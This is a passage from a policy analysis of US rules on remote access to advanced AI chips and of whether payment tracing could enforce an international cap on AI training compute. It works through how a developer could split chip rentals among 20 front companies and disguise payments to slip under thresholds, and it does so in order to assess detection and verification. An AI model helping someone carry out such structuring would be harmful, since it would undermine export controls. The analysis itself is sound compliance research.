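The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying statute so that BIS could license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not passed the Senate by mid-November. The AI Overwatch Act contains similar language. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach that bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* for Bloomberg. Congress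 had not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

BIS acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China or another country on the restricted list. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

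The rule applies to the data centre's operator as well as the seller, even if the chips arrived years ago. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained that a Chinese company also can't avoid the rule by having another firm rent the chips and train a model for it.

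BIS may lack the authority for some of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that the bureau had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. If the defence bill passes with the remote-access language, that objection will be much weaker for future rentals.

The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs will not settle the argument about past rentals. BIS now says that an October 2023 rule, which covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, already applied to some of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocked this as a prohibition nobody had been able to see. WilmerHale reported a narrower version, in which the old rule applied if the Chinese customer used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues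 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) called the bureau's claims about earlier deals "contestable".

The new rule concerns chips abroad, so it appears to leave a Chinese company free to rent chips in an American data centre unless another restriction applies to that company. The 2024 proposal would have identified such customers, but it remains unfinished, and the United States now has stricter checks on a data centre in Johor than on one in Texas.

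### Rentals on record

The most detailed public case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. According to the Wall Street Journal's findings, summarised in Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, it got access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth up to $100 million. A bank would have seen only an Indonesian company buying servers, but the operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer. This suggests that it bought them for INF Tech, which could bring the deal under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule.

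Larger Chinese companies have rented computing power too. In 2024 it emerged that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had been renting advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, according to ServerNews' *Безоблачно*, a Russian summary of trade press reports. Other Chinese firms had used Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds since at least 2023. Telepolis described allegations that ByteDance and Alibaba had trained their main language models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the Trump administration has accused a third developer, Moonshot AI, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, but gives no details of the evidence.

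Most of these accounts are second-hand, but Tencent has since confirmed that the practice was common. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China", regardless of when they started leasing or building abroad. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*, the Hürriyet Daily News article that quoted him, also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027.

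In these accounts, the companies rented under their own names, or at least the providers seem to have known who they were. No public case therefore shows how well bank records would expose a disguised rental, so the best guide is how similar disguises worked in other trades.

### One order split among twenty customers

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days at $2.50 per chip per hour. Prices vary by provider and contract length, but a somewhat different price would not change the argument. The developer would need 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 24 × 90), which would cost $54 million, close to the $50 million that Egan and Heim gave as the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

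An order this size attracts attention. Egan and Heim noted that customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually have to negotiate with a sales team, which will want to know whether they can pay. But the developer could split the order among 20 companies, with each ordering 500 chips.

| | One customer | Each of 20 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 500 |
| Cost for 90 days | $54 million | $2.7 million |
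| Monthly bill | $18 million | $900,000 |
| Maximum operations in 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Share of the November rule's limit | about 13 times | two-thirds |

The operation counts are based on an H100 performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A single customer would pass Egan and Heim's threshold within the first month, while each of the 20 would finish at about a fifth of that threshold, well below the level that triggers the first warning.

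Bank customers do the same when they split a large cash deposit into several below the $10,000 reporting limit. This is called structuring, and it is a crime in the United States even if the money was earned legally. A bank can add up one customer's deposits, but here each customer is a different company, and $900,000 a month is an ordinary bill for a firm developing AI products.

The November rule deals with part of the problem. WilmerHale reads it to mean that BIS adds up the computing power that all the covered companies receive at one data centre, or at several that share work. Twenty openly Chinese customers with 500 chips each would then exceed the limit together. Katten's summary refers to a single company, so operators may want BIS to clarify this. But on either reading, splitting the chips among 20 companies would still avoid the limit if the companies appear to have no connection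 with China, or if they rent from 20 unconnected data centres.

### What could still connect the customers

Splitting the order makes the computing less useful. Chips training one large model constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections. If all 20 customers are in one building, they will have to ask the provider to join their clusters or move huge amounts of data between their accounts, and the provider would notice either. Customers scattered over 20 sites could more easily run separate experiments or run a finished model for the public, so splitting hides those uses better than it hides the training of a single very large model.

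The accounts may also resemble one another. Twenty companies are probably connected if they signed up in the same fortnight, log in from the same few addresses and stop work on the same day. Company registers can also reveal shared directors, and identity papers may show the same beneficial owner. A provider could compare its own customers in these ways using information it already has or would collect under a KYC scheme.

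Comparing customers across providers is harder, because competitors that swap customer lists may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggested a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It would work well if the same passport number or bank account appeared on both lists, but it would find nothing if each of the 20 companies had its own director and account.

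Payments may reveal more in that case, because all the money ultimately has to come from the developer. If one account in Hong Kong sends about $900,000 to each of 20 companies every month, that account's bank can see all 20 transfers. A New York correspondent bank might also see them if the money moves in dollars. The transfers and the cloud bills would rise and fall at about the same time, so an investigator with both sets of records could match them, as the Panel matched Glocom's cash deposits to payments abroad.

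A careful developer would pay through several intermediaries, vary the sums and send some of the money in stablecoins. It could afford to do this. The sellers of the *Wise Honest*'s coal agreed to pay about a quarter of the cargo's price to a broker who could disguise it. The same share of $54 million would be $13.5 million, enough to pay 20 willing owners very well for the use of companies that already have customers and a history. Every document would be genuine, as it was when freelancers lent their payment accounts to North Korean programmers.

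Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits of how much computing a provider has supplied to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. An auditor who visited several providers could spot customers that each provider had seen only once. Tracking the chips' location would help much less, because rented chips are where they are supposed to be. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track location.

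### Privacy and the smaller providers

Egan and Heim's scheme relies on billing data to protect privacy. Finding links between customers requires more data, such as log-in records, funding sources and owners' personal details, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. Twenty start-ups from the same business incubator might share an address and an investor, begin renting in the same month and use the same log-in addresses. On paper they would look much like the 20 companies in the example. Requiring providers to report every such group would give the government confidential information about many young companies, but questioning the companies first might tip off the few that were fronts.

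The cost of the checks would also fall on smaller companies than Egan and Heim expected. They thought a threshold as high as GPT-4 would affect only a few of the largest providers and a handful of customers. The November rule's limit of about 750 H100s is far lower. At $2.50 an hour each, that many chips bring in about $16 million a year, which is within reach of a small cloud company with no compliance department. Its lenders may also ask who owns its customers, since Katten advised those who finance foreign data centres to review the customers' ownership.

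Chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Before November, Nvidia had told buyers that it would not supply those who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. After the rule came out, sellers warned smaller cloud companies that they would lose their supply if they rented any capacity to Chinese customers, CNBC reported, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip buyers told to rule out Chinese firms as customers*. A small provider is in a weak position to argue with its supplier, so it will probably turn away a Chinese company that wants 20 chips for medical research. That company could lawfully have rented the chips under its own name, but it now has a reason to ask someone in Singapore to open the account.

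## Could financial tracing enforce an international limit on AI computing?

The Security Council and the United States imposed the rules described so far on other countries' companies and officials. Under an international limit on AI computing, governments would also be restricting themselves. No such limit exists, but an imagined one helps to test the idea. Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, and appointed a panel of experts to look for breaches. The argument for having the experts trace payments would have five premises:

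1. Anyone who breaks the limit in secret has to buy or rent a great deal of computing power.
2. The money passes through banks and sellers that keep records.
3. The experts can get hold of those records.
4. The records show who the buyer is and what the computing was for.
5. Somebody acts on what the experts find.

The argument depends on all five. Even if each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of breaches would end in a penalty.

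### How large a hidden purchase would be

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10²⁷ operations would take 278 million chip-hours. A developer would need about 129,000 chips to finish in 90 days. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $700 million. An H100 server normally holds eight chips, so buying them would cost about $3.5 billion at the price in the Greg Lui indictment, roughly $220,000 a server. The real cost would be higher, because chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

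A small company could not easily explain a bill like that, but lawful trade in AI chips is so large that the sum alone would not attract attention. Megaspeed spent more than $3.5 billion in two years, and in about six months the US government approved seven times as many chips for Chinese companies as this training run would need. Investigators would have to look for buyers with no evident reason to want so many chips. Large cloud companies always have a reason, so this method would not identify them.

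The experts could search only part of the trade, though. Few companies sell the most advanced chips in quantity, and orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars take months to negotiate. A list of large buyers might have thousands of names rather than millions.

The developer could also spread the same training run over a year. It would then need about 32,000 chips and cost $58 million a month, which is still a lot to hide. A lower limit would be a bigger problem for financial tracing. If researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, governments will have to lower the limit to keep its effect, and they will then have to look for smaller purchases. The American rule of November 2026 already applies to rentals that many ordinary companies could afford.

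### Payments that stay inside one country

A company that already owns 500,000 H100s could use a quarter of them on a forbidden model for three months without buying anything. Its electricity bill would not reveal this, because the chips would use about as much power on a permitted job.

Governments could deal with this by declaring their existing chips when the agreement began. The experts could then check the declarations against old payment records. If a seller's invoices showed that a company had bought 60,000 chips but it declared only 45,000, the experts could ask about the other 15,000. They would need to do this soon, because under the five-year rule American banks could begin discarding records of January 2023 chip payments in January 2028. Sellers may keep their invoices and serial numbers for longer.

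Financial tracing is harder when a country makes its own chips. When a Chinese developer buys Chinese chips in yuan, both accounts can be at state-owned banks, and no foreign bank has a record of the sale. Chinese chipmakers have bought much of their manufacturing equipment abroad, so outsiders can trace some of those payments. They might then be able to estimate how many chips a factory could produce, but not identify who bought the chips.

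The United States would be just as hard for outsiders to check. If an American developer buys Nvidia servers for a data centre in Texas, the money moves between American banks, and only the American government can demand the records. Foreign experts would have to rely on it to investigate one of its own leading companies. Financial tracing would therefore work best against countries that have to buy chips or rent computing abroad, and worst against the two countries most likely to train the largest models.

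### Getting the records

The Panel could request records but had no power to compel anyone to provide them. In 2018 it sent 387 letters to governments, companies and others and visited 17 countries, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018). The UN Panel of Experts (2019) still rated the financial sanctions among the most poorly enforced, and found that global banks had unknowingly handled North Korean payments. The UN Panel of Experts (2022) complained of patchy cooperation from some governments, companies and individuals.

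A treaty could strengthen its experts' position if member governments promised to supply records within 60 days and agreed to treat silence as a sign of a breach. The November rule's presumption against exporters with evasive customers is similar, but it works because the exporter wants to keep selling. A government that had broken an AI agreement might rather be suspected than supply proof. It would also have an excuse for withholding the records, since a data centre's accounts reveal its prices, suppliers and clients to competitors.

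American export controls would give China another reason to withhold payment records. A record showing how a Chinese company obtained its Nvidia chips could help American prosecutors convict its suppliers, so China would be reluctant to give it to a panel with an American member unless Washington promised not to use it in court. Washington might be unwilling to promise that while its controls remained in force.

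The experts could instead rely on governments that already have subpoena powers and intelligence services, as the MSMT does. This would produce more records, but the accused country could say that its rivals had selected them. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, wrote in its *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) that some Council members appear to feel that the MSMT lacks the authority of a body the Council created. The group suggested that the MSMT could gain credibility by admitting more members and explaining more about how it works. An AI panel would face the same doubts and would have to overcome them among the governments it accused.

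### Sixteen right answers among 216

Even with full access to the records, the experts would have to identify the disguised buyers. In a hypothetical case, the world's chip sellers and cloud companies have 10,000 large customers, and 20 of them are fronts for somebody who wants to break the limit. An automated screen checks every customer's payments, owners and line of business. It catches 80 per cent of the fronts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest customers. A real screen could do much worse than these assumed rates, especially once the fronts learned what it checked.

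The screen would catch 16 of the 20 fronts, but it would also flag about 200 of the 9,980 honest customers. The experts would therefore receive about 216 names, and only 7 per cent of them would be fronts. The screen would correctly clear 98 per cent of honest customers, but there are so many of them that the false flags would far outnumber the correct ones. If there were two fronts instead of 20, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

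If each case took one expert three weeks, a team of eight experts, the size of the Panel, would need 81 weeks to investigate all the flagged names. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only 16 honest customers, or 0.16 per cent of them. Banks still struggle to tell unusual customers from criminal ones after decades of practice, so a new screen is unlikely to be that accurate.

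Adding a second check would help more than refining the first. The table assumes that both checks have the same error rates and that their errors are unrelated.

| | Fronts | Honest customers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large customers | 20 | 9,980 | |
| Flagged by the first screen | 16 | about 200 | 7 per cent |
| Flagged by both checks | about 13 | about 4 | 76 per cent |

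The experts would now have about 17 names instead of 216, though they would have missed seven of the 20 fronts. But the mistakes are unrelated only if the two checks use different kinds of evidence. An honest start-up in Singapore that gets its money from an investor in Hong Kong would look suspicious on every check of payments. A better second check would use evidence about where the chips are or who logs in to them.

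Honest customers on the list could suffer even if the experts eventually cleared them. Sellers have already warned small cloud companies against renting to any Chinese customer, so they would probably avoid a company named on a list of suspects. Aaron Arnold, a former member of the Panel, proposed in RUSI's *How Countries Continue to Underestimate Their Risk Exposure to North Korea* that all UN expert reports on sanctions explain their methods and standard of evidence before naming anyone. If an AI panel did this, a wrongly named company could also challenge those methods or that standard.

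### From the buyer to the computation

Payment records would not show what AI chips had computed, since one large training run and a thousand small experiments can produce the same invoice.

Payment patterns offer some clues about whether a company is training a large model. A company that runs a finished model for the public should have income from customers or advertisers, and its computing bill should rise and fall with demand. A large training run is more likely to produce a steady bill for a few months, with no matching income. This might be enough to raise a question about a small company, but it would not help with a large developer, which does both kinds of work at once and pays for them together.

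Governments could avoid having to prove intent if an AI agreement required everyone to register any group of chips above a certain size, whatever its planned use. In the Chinpo Shipping case, a missing licence was easier to prove than the purpose of a payment. Under a registration rule, a buyer who had paid for 16,000 servers and registered none would be in breach, and invoices, delivery papers and bank records could prove it.

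This rule would cover many data centres that no one is worried about, and their owners would have to accept the paperwork. It also would not detect a registered data centre that trained a forbidden model. Detecting that would require inspecting the data centre's records of each job, or using chips that report how they have been running. Financial tracing can help show that a company has undeclared chips, but it can do very little about the misuse of declared ones. Its value therefore depends on which problem governments think is more likely.

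### What became of the Panel's recommendations

The Panel's record on the last premise is poor. It could only recommend names for the sanctions list, and all the members of the 1718 Committee had to agree to them, according to NK News' *U.S. proposes new North Korea designations at the UN*. Any of the fifteen members could therefore protect a company it did not want listed. Members could also disagree about whether to publish the Panel's work. The 2011 report remained unpublished for this reason, according to the National Committee on North Korea, an American organisation that collects documents on the country.

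Even when the Committee acted on a Panel recommendation, the process could be slow. The Panel recommended action over the *Chong Chon Gang* in 2014, and the Committee listed the ship's operator, Ocean Maritime Management, that July, according to the US House of Representatives' *Written Statement* (2019). That was a year after Panama stopped the ship. If an illegal 90-day training run had begun on the day of the stop, it would have finished about nine months before the listing, and its owner would have the model.

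The Committee could act much faster when its members had already agreed. In March 2018 it listed one individual, 21 companies and other organisations, and 27 ships a day after the United States proposed them, according to NK News. The proposal closely resembled sanctions that the US Treasury had announced on 23 February. Around the same time, NK News reported, the Panel recommended listing seven individuals and three companies for their part in North Korean banking, the luxury goods trade and support for North Korea's spy service. At least six of those seven individuals were not in the US proposal, which named only one.

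The Committee listed three more ships in October 2018, and at the end of that year its list contained 80 individuals and 75 entities. Arnold wrote in autumn 2023 that the Council had adopted no new designations since 2018, despite numerous recommendations from the Panel and from governments. In 2020 the Panel made 39 recommendations, including the blacklisting of 14 ships, according to the Taipei Times (2020). In 2022 it made 30 more. Even before 2018, King's College London wrote in its summary of the 2017 report that the Council had often failed to adopt its own experts' recommendations.

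Arnold wrote that political disagreement, often with Russia and China, stopped the listings, even though the files submitted to the Council often contained detailed records of transactions. He also worked with a RUSI database of nearly 6,000 people, companies, ships and events from the Panel's reports. The UN had listed fewer than 5 per cent of the people, companies and ships in it. This figure slightly overstates the Committee's failure, because the Panel's reports also mention witnesses, victims and people who helped unknowingly. But even after generously allowing for them, many facilitators would remain unlisted.

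Attempts to get round the Committee also failed. A draft resolution from the UN Security Council (2022) would have strengthened the sanctions by listing several individuals directly and letting the Committee list anyone who supported a banned activity, including companies that insured the ships involved. China and Russia vetoed it, as Security Council Report's *S/PV.9048* records. In December 2025 the United States asked the Committee to list seven ships, and China and Russia apparently put the request on hold until the following June, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By August 2026 the Committee had no chair, because the Council's members could not agree on how to share out its committees.

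### Penalties without a committee

The Panel's findings still had some effect. Banks closed accounts that the Panel had identified, and governments could add names to their own sanctions lists. The Maritime Executive reported that the American ambassador Dorothy Shea had urged countries to strike ships off their registers if there was evidence of sanctions evasion, even if the UN had not listed them. A bank can also search the RUSI database for a company that no government has sanctioned. But Arnold found that the firms selling such data to banks often included only those the UN had listed or the Panel had recommended for listing, so the disagreement in New York affected the data that banks elsewhere received.

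Findings about AI chips could have quicker effects than this, because a buyer of advanced chips depends on a small number of suppliers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed more than a year before the US government blacklisted it. The governments of countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment could also cut off a buyer without asking an international committee. Their bans would need to cover the buyer's subsidiaries, which Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed may have missed.

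These penalties would not work against a country that supplied itself. If China had proof that an American developer had broken the limit, it could not stop Nvidia from selling to that developer. It could complain, or leave the agreement and train a larger model of its own. Between the United States and China, the threat of leaving might be the only penalty available, and either government could leave without convincing anyone else. The panel's evidence would matter mostly to other countries, which would want to know whether the complaint was justified.

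A better voting rule could reduce the delay. World Trade Organization members adopt the rulings of their dispute panels unless every member objects, including the one that won. An AI agreement could adopt its experts' findings in the same way, so that the accused country couldn't block them alone. But since December 2019, a losing government has been able to hold up a trade ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges, because the United States blocked new appointments. A powerful country that dislikes a finding can usually obstruct it in a similar way.

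### What verification proposals rely on instead

Proposals for controlling AI computing make little or no use of bank records. Avellar and Grunewald wrote mainly about American export controls, but they also suggested that their methods could help monitor future international agreements on AI safety. None of their ten methods relies on bank records. The closest is a check of export documents, in which auditors choose chips at random and trace them through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs from the manufacturer to the data centre.

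Avellar and Grunewald rated this check's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge the documents or hide behind complicated company structures, so they expected it to catch only buyers of low or moderate sophistication. Tracking every chip through every reseller would also be impractical, particularly when the resellers are foreign and their governments don't cooperate. A bank transfer is harder to forge than an invoice, because two banks hold separate records of it. But adding bank records would not stop smugglers from hiding behind complicated company structures, as the Glocom and Megaspeed investigations showed.

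Avellar and Grunewald had more confidence in three methods that check the chips themselves. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with official records. They can ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back a few chips chosen at random. A buyer who has already shipped the chips to China will struggle to do this. Inspectors can also measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. A signal can't travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back in four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald thought buyers could probably evade any single method. They recommended running the timing check continuously, using video inspections to confirm its results, and sending inspectors only where the risk was high or something looked wrong, though they noted that a buyer could fake a video inspection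 with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expected rival powers to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that could give its owner a decisive advantage, and they wanted governments to find such projects through espionage. They did not propose a treaty limiting AI computing. For terrorists and small hostile states, they proposed controls more like those on uranium, with governments monitoring shipments of AI chips, keeping inventories and using features built into the chips to locate them. Their summary of these measures does not mention bank records.

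They had doubts about some of this too, and called watching rivals' AI projects and confirming know-your-customer information "wicked problems". Such problems have no clear boundaries and no purely technical solution, and each attempted fix can create new difficulties. The false alarms in the example above are one such difficulty, because a stricter screen would push a larger number of honest customers into using somebody else's name.

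Both proposals implicitly treat countries that buy chips differently from countries that can make or openly acquire them. Avellar and Grunewald's methods apply to exports, so they would not cover chips that a country made for its own use. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve their inventories mainly for weaker opponents and rely on threats against strong ones. Financial tracing has the same limits, so it would not fill the largest gap in either proposal.

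Financial tracing could fill a smaller gap. The timing check works only once a chip is switched on and connected, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Sellers' invoices and bank transfers cover that period. If a company in Malaysia pays for 500 servers in March, and only 300 have responded to a timing message by June, an inspector knows that 200 are unaccounted for and whom to ask. The company might be waiting for a building or an electricity connection. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case could not respond to the message, so a buyer would have to find another explanation for them.
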